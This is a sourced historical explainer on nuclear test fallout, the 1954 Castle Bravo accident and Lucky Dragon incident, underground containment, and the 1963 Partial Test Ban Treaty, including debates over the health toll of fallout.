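# Fallout, public protest and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: how nuclear testing moved underground

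## Nuclear tests, fallout and the 1963 treaty in outline

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, is a 1963 agreement in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It came after nine years of public alarm over fallout, the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. More than 120 other states have since joined the treaty. It did not ban underground tests, and all three founding states continued them until 1990 or later.

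### Why states explode the weapons they build

A nuclear weapon releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, at temperatures of up to 100 million degrees Celsius. Designers in the 1940s and 1950s could calculate what ought to happen but could not reproduce it in a laboratory, and their calculations were sometimes badly wrong. The hydrogen bomb in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which set off the public alarm, exploded with two and a half times the expected force. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing the design because its mechanism was so simple, but later designs left far less room for error.

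The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, gave two purposes for testing in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989): developing new weapons and finding out what nuclear explosions do to military equipment. In 1946 the US armed forces anchored more than 90 ships in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, and set off two bombs to see what the explosions would do to the ships. The next Pacific series consisted of "proof tests", which check that a new bomb design works. In Nevada in the 1950s the Americans dropped bombs from aircraft, fired them from cannon and hung them from balloons, sometimes with soldiers holding exercises nearby.

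Much of the development work went into making weapons smaller and lighter. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tonnes and needed a heavy bomber to carry it. A missile warhead had to produce more energy from a fraction of that weight, and each reduction required a new design that had to be tested.

### Fission, fusion and yield

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, in which an atom of uranium or plutonium splits into two smaller atoms and releases energy. The smaller atoms, called fission products, are usually radioactive. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, in which heavy forms of hydrogen combine into larger atoms. In a bomb, only a fission explosion produces enough heat and pressure to start fusion, so every hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb and makes fission products too.

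Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured by the weight of TNT, a chemical explosive, that would release the same amount. A kiloton is equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton to a million. Estimates of the Hiroshima bomb's yield range from 13 to about 15 kilotons. The Castle Bravo test, at 15 megatons, was roughly a thousand times as powerful.

Total yield is a rough guide to fallout, because the share that comes from fission varies from bomb to bomb. The standard figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). UNSCEAR puts the fission share at about half for tests between 0.5 and 5 megatons. The largest explosion ever, a Soviet test of 50 megatons in 1961, drew only 3 per cent of its energy from fission, but that still comes to 1.5 megatons.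 Big weapons caused most of the contamination, because tests of more than a megaton account for over 90 per cent of the fission yield of all atmospheric testing. Fallout was mostly a problem for people downwind of a test site until hydrogen bombs spread it to everyone.

The UN General Assembly set up the committee in 1955 because of concern about fallout. In *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), the UN Environment Programme credits the committee's first report with providing the scientific basis for negotiating the 1963 treaty, though this is not an independent assessment, since both are UN bodies.

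### How fallout forms and where it lands

The fireball of a nuclear explosion vaporises everything inside it. As the fireball rises and cools, the vapour condenses into particles whose size depends largely on the height of the explosion. A fireball that touches the ground sucks up soil, and the fission products condense onto the grains, some of them molten, as Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan describe in *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of their handbook on nuclear weapons effects. The larger grains start to fall within minutes. When a bomb explodes well above the ground, little condenses except its own vaporised parts, which form a very fine dust that stays aloft. The Office of Technology Assessment also notes in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that fallout is far greater when the fireball touches the surface.

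UNSCEAR puts numbers on the difference. When a bomb explodes on the surface, about half of its strontium, caesium and iodine comes down locally or within a few thousand kilometres. For elements that condense at high temperatures, such as zirconium, the figure is three quarters. When a bomb explodes high enough, the committee treats all of the debris as widely dispersed. "High enough" has a formula:

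height in metres = 55 × (yield in kilotons)^0.4

A 15-kiloton bomb has to burst about 160 metres up to avoid heavy local fallout, and a 15-megaton bomb about 2.6 kilometres up. Bursting at that height doesn't remove the fission products, but spreads them more thinly over many more people.

Local fallout is the fallout that lands near the explosion within hours. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, radiation researchers at the US National Cancer Institute, place it within 50 to 500 kilometres of the test in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*, an article in American Scientist (2006). It is dangerous because most fission products decay quickly and it lands before they have done so. Glasstone and Dolan give the rule of thumb that the dose rate falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven. If the dose rate is 1,000 units an hour after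 the explosion, it is 100 units after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. People who are warned in time to shelter or leave in the first hours can therefore avoid a large part of the dose.

Global fallout takes a longer path because large explosions push fine debris into the stratosphere, ten kilometres up or more, where there is no rain to wash it out. In UNSCEAR's model, particles stay in the lower stratosphere for an average of three months to two years, depending on latitude, and then come down over whole hemispheres, mostly in the temperate zones. The northern hemisphere, where most of the tests took place and nearly nine tenths of humanity lives, received about five times as much strontium-90 as the southern in the peak years.

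Most of the short-lived isotopes in fallout that enters the stratosphere decay before it lands. Less than 5 per cent of the short-lived iodine-131 that reached the ground came through the stratosphere, compared with about 90 per cent of the long-lived strontium-90. A town downwind of the Nevada tests and a town in Scotland therefore received different mixes of radioactive substances as well as different amounts.

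### Strontium-90, iodine-131 and carbon-14

Three radioactive isotopes (variants of an element that differ in atomic weight) come up repeatedly in the dispute over testing. Each has a half-life, the time it takes for half of any quantity to decay, and each enters the body by a different route. Inside the body, their radiation can damage DNA and so raise the risk of cancer.

Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years. It starts as krypton gas and becomes strontium only after two decays, when the larger fallout particles have already begun to fall, so it tends to settle on small particles and travel far. In the first year it contaminates crops and pasture directly, and in later years plants take it up through their roots. Because strontium chemically resembles calcium, people who eat the contaminated food or drink the milk build some of it into their bones, where it can stay for years next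 to the marrow that makes blood cells. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, everyone has carried some strontium-90 in their bones since the large hydrogen bomb tests. Growing children lay down bone fastest, which is why baby teeth later became evidence of exposure.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so it does its harm within weeks. It falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and the iodine passes into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck that needs iodine to make hormones, concentrates both radioactive and ordinary iodine. In an example from Simon, Bouville and Land, a girl born in 1951 in St. George, Utah, downwind of the Nevada test site, would have received an estimated thyroid dose of 0.3 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) if she drank commercial cow's milk, 2 gray if she drank goat's milk, and 0.04 gray if she drank no milk.

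Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike nitrogen in the air, so it is not a fission product. It joins the carbon dioxide that plants absorb. People take it in almost entirely with food, and it spreads through the body as ordinary carbon does. The yearly dose is very small, but the half-life is about 5,700 years, so calculating the total dose means adding up tiny doses to people not yet born. Fusion also releases large numbers of neutrons, so even a "clean" hydrogen bomb, one with little fission, makes carbon-14.

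### How rock holds an explosion in

A deeply buried nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it within thousandths of a second and opens a cavity full of steam and other gases. The cavity grows for a few tenths of a second, until its pressure drops to roughly the weight of the rock above. Meanwhile, the shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outwards. After the wave passes, the rock springs back and locks together around the cavity like the stones of an arch. This compressed shell, which engineers call a "containment cage", closes cracks that the blast opened. Gas that gets through seeps into the pores of the rock beyond. The steam condenses as the cavity cools or its roof falls in, and plugs block the shaft used to lower the bomb. Most of the radioactive material ends up in a pool of melted rock at the bottom of the cavity, which then solidifies.

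Designers also drill down to the pool afterwards and work out from samples how well the weapon performed. The first test meant to keep everything underground was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion inside a Nevada mesa in September 1957. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the physics chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 report, lists two aims for the test, which were to release no radioactivity into the air and to find out whether instruments could still collect the data that weapons designers needed. Rainier succeeded at both, and the second success mattered a great deal for what followed because it suggested that a state could keep testing without producing fallout.

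Containment was a matter of experience before it was a matter of theory. It took more than ten years of underground testing before anyone had a good physical account of why the debris stayed down, and early explanations amounted to little more than what the chapter calls a "mystical magical membrane". The working rule for depth, in the form American testers had settled on by the 1980s, is:

depth in feet = 400 × the cube root of the yield in kilotons

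with a minimum of 600 feet. Because of the cube root, an explosion eight times as powerful needs a hole only twice as deep, and 150 kilotons calls for about 2,100 feet (some 650 metres). An earlier version of the rule used 300 in place of 400. When testers followed it exactly, in October 1958, radioactive material broke through to the surface. Such an escape is called venting. The worst American case after the treaty was Baneberry, in Nevada in 1970, where wet clay and a nearby fault probably let the gases out. Monitors followed the debris as far as the Canadian border.

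### Timeline, 1945 to 1996

A year after Rainier, the three nuclear powers began a moratorium, a voluntary halt to testing that no treaty required. The United States prepared for it by carrying out 13 tests in the last week or so of October 1958.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States explodes the first nuclear device, Trinity, in New Mexico, and bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. |
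| August 1949 | The Soviet Union carries out its first test, in Kazakhstan. |
| October 1952 | The United States explodes the first hydrogen device, Mike, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, with a yield of 10.4 megatons. |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo spreads fallout over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. |
| September 1957 | Rainier shows that rock can contain a small explosion completely. |
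| November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observe the moratorium until the Soviet Union resumes testing; France begins its own tests in 1960. |
| August 1963 | The three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow; it takes effect in October. |
| 1974 | France, which never joined the treaty, ends its atmospheric tests; the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. |
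| 1980 | China, also outside the treaty, carries out the last atmospheric test by any country. |
| September 1996 | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers underground tests as well, opens for signature; it is still not in force. |

### Four views of the treaty

People who agree on these events interpret the treaty differently. Some see it as a victory for protest, in which frightened parents, scientists and non-nuclear states forced governments to stop tests they wanted to continue. Others see it as a bargain between states that signed only because the terms suited their military and diplomatic interests. A more hostile view is that the treaty merely moved testing underground, removing the fallout that had made people object while weapons development continued. Many of its supporters in 1963 defended it as a first step towards ending all testing, limited to what the powers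 could agree on at the time.

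## The Castle Bravo test and the Lucky Dragon, 1954

Castle Bravo resulted from a hurried American effort to build a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Mike device of 1952 weighed about 36 tonnes, filled a three-storey building and used fuel that had to be refrigerated. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that its engineers could readily turn into a bomb, and the United States refocused its next Pacific test series, Operation Castle, on a deliverable weapon. According to *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), some senators and generals thought the future of the free world might depend on the first test.

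The Bravo device stood on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll and exploded at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March 1954. It was still 28 February in Greenwich and Washington, so both dates appear in print. The historian Wellerstein, in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), called the outcome "the greatest single radiological disaster in American history".

### Why the yield was 15 megatons

The designers expected much less than 15 megatons, though exactly how much less is hard to say. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives 6 megatons. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, the Los Alamos physicists Bates and Chadwick (2024) put the result at roughly twice the calculated yield, which implies 7 or 8. Los Alamos telegraphed its final estimate to the scientists in charge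 of the test on 18 February 1954, but Kunkle and Ristvet, who cite the telegram, describe the most probable yield only as substantially below the maximum. For the maximum, they report that the designers thought 15 megatons possible and told the testers not to expect it but to allow for it in their safety planning.

For decades the standard explanation for Bravo's excess yield was lithium-7. The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with the deuterium and releases more neutrons. Lithium-6 was scarce, so about 60 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was the more common lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and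 another neutron. According to this explanation, the unplanned supply of tritium and neutrons more than doubled the yield.

Part of the lithium-7 story is true. On the day of the test, a physics journal published one of the first estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, and the figure was about a seventh of the modern one. By July Los Alamos had raised its own estimate more than sixfold. But Bates and Chadwick call the explanation false. When Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results using Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and concede that nobody may ever find it. Their paper gives the results of the simulations but not the details, so outsiders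 cannot check them, though Los Alamos had no obvious reason to reject an explanation its own staff had repeated for years.

### The cloud, hour by hour

At midnight, less than seven hours before the explosion, the test's commanders met for a weather briefing. The trade winds near the surface were blowing away from Rongelap and the other inhabited atolls to the east. The air between about 1,500 and 4,500 metres was almost calm. As the worst case, the forecasters assumed a wind of 10 knots towards Rongelap, which they calculated would take 12 to 15 hours to carry debris there. *The Bravo Accident*, an account of the test among the Marshall Islands' nuclear documents, adds that the outlook for Bikini worsened to "unfavorable" that night and that the task force sent its ships 50 miles (80 kilometres) further out to sea but left the islanders where they were.

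Within seconds of the explosion the fireball was about five kilometres across. It sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, which became coated with fission products. After one minute it had risen nearly 14 kilometres, and after five minutes the cloud stopped rising at about 35 kilometres, deep in the stratosphere. After ten minutes the head of the cloud was 120 kilometres wide and growing, and debris was already falling from its base.

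The fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres from the explosion, within five hours. It contained grains up to half a millimetre across and kept falling for another 12 hours, in amounts that could have killed anyone living there, but those islands were uninhabited. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet find most convincing, the inhabited islands lay at the extreme edge of the fallout, so a modest change in its path could have made the accident far worse.

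The navy evacuated Rongelap on 3 March, two days after the test. The National Security Archive counts 236 Marshallese evacuated from Rongelap and the more distant atoll of Utirik, along with 28 American servicemen from a weather station on Rongerik. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665, so most of them were not evacuated. Drinking water collected on Rongelap during the evacuation contained 2 to 25 times the radioactivity that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed in its operations. The AEC built and tested US nuclear weapons and also judged the safety of the tests.

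Many of the evacuees suffered nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. Some weeks later people began to lose their hair and develop skin sores. Thyroid tumours appeared from 1963 onwards, eventually in 20 of the 29 people who had been children on Rongelap during the test. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute claims that fallout explains thyroid disease among the Marshallese, but accept as "clear beyond doubt" that the people of Rongelap, especially the children, suffered medically from their exposure.

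### Why nobody evacuated the islands first

The Americans had taken more care with Mike, moving the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship before the test. Monitors could afterwards account for only about 5 per cent of the debris, and many of those involved concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Military budgets were also shrinking, so the planners of Castle decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating the islanders, while insisting that no test should endanger them.

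The planners built some caution into their forecasts. They plotted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion instead of the usual six, and they included smaller particles than before. Their critical mistake was to assume that dangerous debris would come only from a column 15 miles (24 kilometres) wide below the stratosphere. They expected anything higher to take more than 12 hours to land, by which time it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity. The debris actually came from a cloud around 100 miles across, and its coarse coral grains fell much faster than the planners had allowed for. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the cloud from the Mike test, had reported in July 1953 that fallout might have come from the upper part of that cloud, but the planners saw this as a largely academic question.

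Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, gave the public a simpler explanation on 31 March, saying that the wind had shifted. The test's military commander and scientific director disagreed. In an internal memorandum of 12 April, they wrote that the wind forecast had been off by about 10 degrees at the altitudes that mattered, in the wrong direction but well within normal forecasting error. The air force's weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look incompetent.

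Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the idea that Bravo's unexpected yield was to blame for the fallout. Castle Union, a later and smaller test in the series, yielded 7 megatons and still produced a cloud 29 kilometres high and more than 70 kilometres wide within ten minutes. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable fallout on Rongelap. Unlike most of them, Bravo exploded on the reef, because its instruments needed long, rigid pipes laid over solid ground. Four of the six Castle tests took place on barges, partly to reduce local fallout.

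Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency that published the history, and they defend the task force against charges of recklessness. But their account rules out the task force's two best excuses, the wind and the yield, and that part of the argument is more believable because it weakens their own defence.

It is harder to settle whether the planners should have known better. Norair Lulejian, an air force officer who worked on fallout prediction, argued afterwards that anyone who had scaled up the results of a small surface test in Nevada would have cancelled the shot. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that naval scientists had done this months earlier, and that their calculation placed the inhabited atolls well out of danger. But even without an accurate forecast, the planners could have evacuated Rongelap if they had been as cautious as a similar task force was in 1952, when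 it knew even less.

### Project 4.1

Doctors at Kwajalein, an American naval base to the south, treated and studied the evacuees. The study was Project 4.1 of Operation Castle's research projects. Many Marshallese came to believe that the United States had exposed them deliberately to find out what fallout does to people. Their suspicion was strengthened by evidence that the commanders knew winds were blowing towards Rongelap. Witnesses repeated this evidence at a congressional hearing in 1994.

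The wind evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, debris in the air layers moving towards Rongelap would have sunk into the trade winds and blown back to Bikini before reaching Rongelap, and photographs of the cloud support this account. The planning documents show no intent to expose anyone, but they suggest that the planners took a risk to save money and trouble.

The complaint about the medical study is harder to answer than the charge about the test. The islanders were on a military base, under the control of the government that had injured them, and their doctors were also gathering information that the military wanted. Later American decisions did little to build trust. In April 1955 American officials discussed letting people return to Rongelap if they kept to the southern islands and did not "eat too many shellfish". They postponed the move, but the atoll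 was still seriously contaminated when the islanders went back in 1957. In 1985 more than 300 of them left aboard the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship.

### The Lucky Dragon

The United States had closed an area of some 57,000 square miles (about 150,000 square kilometres) around the test sites, called the Danger Area. The name misled people then and later, because the area was meant to keep foreign observers from estimating the yield of the bombs, and the main danger to an intruder was possible attack by American ships or aircraft. To guard against fallout, the planners separately drew a wedge stretching 500 miles from the test site in the direction of the upper winds, and searched it for ships before each test.

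On 1 March a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru or Lucky Dragon No. 5, was fishing 14 miles (23 kilometres) outside the Danger Area with 23 men on board. Nobody had warned the crew that a test was imminent, and American radar and patrol planes failed to detect the boat. When ash began to fall, the men did not know what it was, so they stayed on deck and breathed it in. They developed radiation sickness and sailed home to the port of Yaizu, arriving on 14 March.

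Merril Eisenbud, the AEC's health and safety chief, arrived in Tokyo eight days later. Early estimates put the crew's exposure at about 70 roentgens (the unit then used for gamma radiation), but Eisenbud thought the true figure might be twice, ten times or a hundred times as high. Later research put it at 290 roentgens; the limit for the AEC's own staff was 3.9. By May the commission's doctors had found radioactive material in the men's urine. The sickest had such low white blood cell counts that the doctors would not assume everyone would survive.

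The two governments quarrelled over the evidence. The Americans wanted to examine the patients and obtain samples of the ash, but would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked. The Japanese gave them little access to the patients or the ash. The Japanese government later explained that the patients feared American doctors would treat them as "experimental material", much the same fear that Project 4.1 aroused among the Marshallese. The American embassy also asked whether any of the fishermen had communist connections, and the Japanese foreign ministry found none.

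Contaminated catches of tuna, a staple food in Japan, caused alarm at markets far beyond Yaizu. The United States then extended the closed area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which shut Japanese boats out of a large stretch of the Pacific. In July an American official told the State Department that a cannery on the West Coast had found three radioactive tuna imported from Japan. The department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

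Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September 1954. The immediate cause was liver disease, and people have argued ever since about how far radiation was responsible. Even the National Security Archive's publications differ. Burr and Montford (2003) wrote in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that radiation "certainly played a role", but the archive's 2014 collection says only that it may have aggravated his illness. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If an infection damaged his liver during treatment, radiation did not kill him directly, but it was still the reason he was in hospital.

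The American government sent his widow a cheque for one million yen, about $2,800. In January 1955, after months of bargaining, it paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and the other tests. The Japanese side had discussed figures between $1 million and $4.2 million. The Marshallese victims of Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

### What the government said and what it knew

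Before the series, the Eisenhower administration had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific, and it tried to keep words such as "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. The return of the Lucky Dragon made that impossible. At the 31 March press conference, Strauss blamed the wind and also claimed that the boat had been inside the Danger Area. American officials denied that fallout had caused the crew's illness. Strauss then undid much of the reassurance by telling a reporter that a hydrogen bomb could be large enough "to take out" any city.

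Within a week of the test, government scientists worked out that much of the fallout came from the head of the cloud, in the stratosphere. In early April the AEC's director of military application explained this to the commission's senior scientific advisers. An air force reconstruction soon showed the main fallout as a band about 170 miles long and 35 miles wide, covering roughly 5,000 square miles (13,000 square kilometres). Kunkle and Ristvet think the band was considerably wider. By either estimate, a single bomb exploded at ground level could contaminate an area far larger than any city, and people well beyond the reach of the blast would have to take shelter or leave.

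Strauss may have believed what he said about the wind at the press conference. That day, the AEC's advisers heard that heavy fallout had covered only a strip about 20 miles wide, which would be consistent with a small cloud blown off course. But on 9 April the task force told the AEC that the forecast had been nearly right. Other misleading claims continued. In December, for example, Strauss wrote to the secretary of state that the navy had evacuated Rongelap and Utirik "immediately".

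### How the accident became a world event

Earlier tests had also spread fallout. In 1948 instruments at Kwajalein picked up traces from an explosion more than 400 miles away, and the Mike test had been two thirds as powerful as Bravo. Neither test caused an international crisis. More Marshallese than fishermen were exposed to Bravo's fallout, but the Marshallese lived in a territory that the United States administered for the United Nations. After the accident they were on an American base, where the navy controlled who could see them and what the outside world learned.

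The Lucky Dragon's fishermen returned to Japan, whose government could demand an explanation. There was ash on the boat and in its catch, and Japan had no atomic secrecy laws to stop its scientists from analysing the ash and publishing the results. The scientists found uranium-237, an isotope that forms when fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. In London, the physicist Joseph Rotblat used such findings to work out that the bomb had a final fission stage, which produced far more radioactive fallout than official statements implied. From then on, the US Atomic Energy Commission was no longer the only authority on what its tests released.

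In Japan, where the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still living with the effects of radiation, the accident set off a mass movement. In May 1954 women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs. By the summer of 1955 it had more than 30 million signatures, over a third of the population, and the organised international campaign that followed built on it. In October 1954 the Japanese foreign minister asked the United States to move its tests as far away as possible or, failing that, to make them smaller.

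Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. On 20 April, representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests in their area, or at least to ensure proper precautions and compensation. The US government called their suggestions reasonable but defended the tests as serving peace and security. It told the islanders that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health.

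The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, rejected a halt to testing on 30 April. They believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. President Eisenhower was more tempted by the idea. As Burr and Montford recount, he complained to the National Security Council in May that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the tests continued.

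## How much harm fallout did, and how much the treaty prevented

While the tests continued, scientists argued about how many people the fallout would harm. Both sides thought that global fallout gave the average person only a small dose. They disagreed about whether a very small dose does any harm, and about whether to judge the tests by the risk to one person or by the number of victims worldwide.

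### One person's risk and the world's

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) compared fallout with background radiation, the natural dose that everyone receives from rocks, food and cosmic rays. This averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed.) In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Meyers (2021) quotes two of the commission's pamphlets on the Nevada tests. In 1955 the commission denied that fallout was "a serious hazard to any living thing outside the test site". In 1957 it promised that the average American's exposure would be small compared with natural background radiation.

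Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, compared the risk from fallout with the risks people accept in everyday life, and thought falling behind in nuclear weapons was far more dangerous. In 1958 the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter told magazine readers that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months.

Teller also argued that further tests would lead to "clean" hydrogen bombs with almost no fission. According to the physicist von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, this argument turned Eisenhower against a test ban. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, asked Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading designers, to write an article denouncing the clean bomb. Sakharov treated the request as more than propaganda, according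 to the American Institute of Physics in *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

Sakharov calculated how much carbon-14 the neutrons from 50 megatons of explosions would make and how large a dose it would give each person. He estimated that it would cause about 40 cancers, hereditary diseases and other serious illnesses a year in a future population of 30 billion. Because carbon-14 atoms last about 8,270 years on average, this small yearly number adds up to some 330,000 people, or 6,600 for each megaton of a perfectly clean bomb. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) gives a figure of about 10,000 per megaton for an ordinary bomb, which also spreads fission products.

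A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar calculation in Science. He estimated that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would eventually cause 55,000 children to be born with serious physical or mental defects, along with 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborn babies.

The estimates of hereditary harm have held up least well, because researchers have followed the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors for decades without finding the inherited damage that Pauling and Sakharov feared. Sakharov underestimated the cancer risk, assuming that one sievert gives a person a 1 to 2 per cent chance of developing cancer, whereas the US National Academies put it at 5 to 20 per cent in 2006. But he also assumed a future population of 30 billion, while UNSCEAR, the UN radiation committee, assumes 10 billion, and this roughly offsets his low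 risk figure. Von Hippel scales Sakharov's result up to the 440 megatons that all countries had exploded in the atmosphere by 1980 and gets 3 million victims over thousands of years. The equivalent modern estimate is 1.3 to 5.2 million.

### Does a very small dose do any harm?

Pauling and Sakharov relied on what scientists now call the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to dose down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. The reasoning is that even one particle of radiation can damage a cell's DNA, and the cell may repair it wrongly. The rival view is that the body repairs slight damage so well that doses below some threshold do no harm.

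The linear model makes the arithmetic easy, because nobody needs to know how the dose is spread among people:

expected cancers = average dose × population × risk per sievert

The world average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, according to UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. The world had about 3.2 billion people, so the collective dose that year was about 352,000 person-sieverts. At the National Academies' lower figure of a 5 per cent cancer risk per sievert, that dose would eventually cause about 18,000 cancers, and at 20 per cent about 70,000. Roughly half of these cancers would be fatal.

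By the same numbers, an average person's risk was between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 45,000, and cancer is common anyway. Teller could therefore call the risk trivial and Pauling could call the toll terrible without either getting the arithmetic wrong. Unlike smokers, though, people downwind of a test had not chosen their exposure.

If doses below a threshold of 100 millisieverts are harmless, the toll from global fallout drops from tens of thousands to zero, because the average person received only about 1 millisievert from fallout between 1945 and 1999. The only remaining victims would be people with much larger doses, such as the Marshallese, the Lucky Dragon's crew and villagers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. If the threshold were 3 millisieverts, about 40,000 of the 180,000 people in the local fallout area around the Nevada site would also exceed it.

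The AEC's comparison with background radiation does not settle whether fallout was harmful. If the linear model is right, background radiation also causes cancers, about 22 times as many each year as the fallout of 1963. If radiation is instead harmless below some threshold, the natural dose still has to be counted, and it adds up to about 170 millisieverts over 70 years. If the threshold is a lifetime total lower than that, fallout adds to a dose that is already harmful. A threshold supports the AEC's case only if it is a dose rate below which cells can repair damage as fast as it occurs.

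Direct evidence is hard to get because the expected effect is so small. *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population* explains that most of what scientists know about the risk comes from the atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant. A study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States comes closer to the conditions of fallout. In 2023 the study found that deaths from solid cancers rose with cumulative dose, even at low dose rates, and that a straight line fitted the data, according to the Nuclear News article *Nuclear worker data examined in new low-dose radiation health effects study*. This favours Pauling and Sakharov's assumption, but the study covers working adults, so it provides little evidence about children.

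### The St. Louis baby teeth

In 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, began planning to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. Bone samples were hard to obtain from living children, so the group's Baby Tooth Survey used the baby teeth that children shed, which take up strontium-90 while they form, before birth and in infancy. Parents were asked to send in the teeth with details such as the child's date of birth and whether the mother had breastfed. Volunteers sorted the teeth, and laboratory staff measured the strontium-90 in batches of similar ones. By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth.

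Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in Science in November 1961. Strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s. The survey later found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950, before the big hydrogen bomb tests.

The fiftyfold rise can't have influenced the treaty's negotiators, although accounts of how the treaty came about often mention it. Children start losing their baby teeth at about six, so those born in 1963 had none to send until the end of the decade. In 1963, parents and politicians knew about the earlier, smaller rise, and they knew that much heavier fallout had come down since.

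The survey measured exposure and did not follow the children's health. A fiftyfold increase from almost nothing can still be a small dose, and estimating the number of cancers from it again requires a risk per sievert. Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023) tried to make that estimate in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*. But the teeth did show that strontium-90 from distant explosions was entering the bodies of ordinary American children, and parents did not have to rely on the AEC to know it.

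### How many Americans died

The best-known official estimate, by the National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covered tests in Nevada and abroad. The agencies reconstructed doses from old fallout measurements and multiplied them by risks derived mainly from atomic bomb survivors. They estimated that external radiation would cause about 22,000 extra cancers, half of them fatal, in an American population that would develop some 60 million cancers anyway. The Associated Press reported in *Report Links Nuclear Tests, Cancer* (2003) that a committee of the National Research Council judged the draft report "well done".

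A rough calculation supports the figure of 22,000 cancers. Beck (2000), in *External Radiation Exposure to the Population of the Continental U.S*, estimated that large tests outside Nevada gave the average American about 0.7 millisieverts of external radiation. Nevada fallout added a similar amount. For 160 million people, the combined dose is about 224,000 person-sieverts. If that dose caused 22,000 cancers, the risk was about 10 per cent per sievert, which is well within the National Academies' range.

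Other totals from the same study differ mainly in what they include. Grist, an environmental magazine, repeated an early press figure of at least 15,000 deaths. IEER, an American research institute critical of nuclear weapons, reached about 17,000 by adding thyroid cancer and radiation from inside the body. These additions look reasonable. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* puts the internal dose at 66,000 person-sieverts, which at the same 10 per cent means about 3,300 more deaths. IEER's allowance for thyroid cancer is about 2,500.

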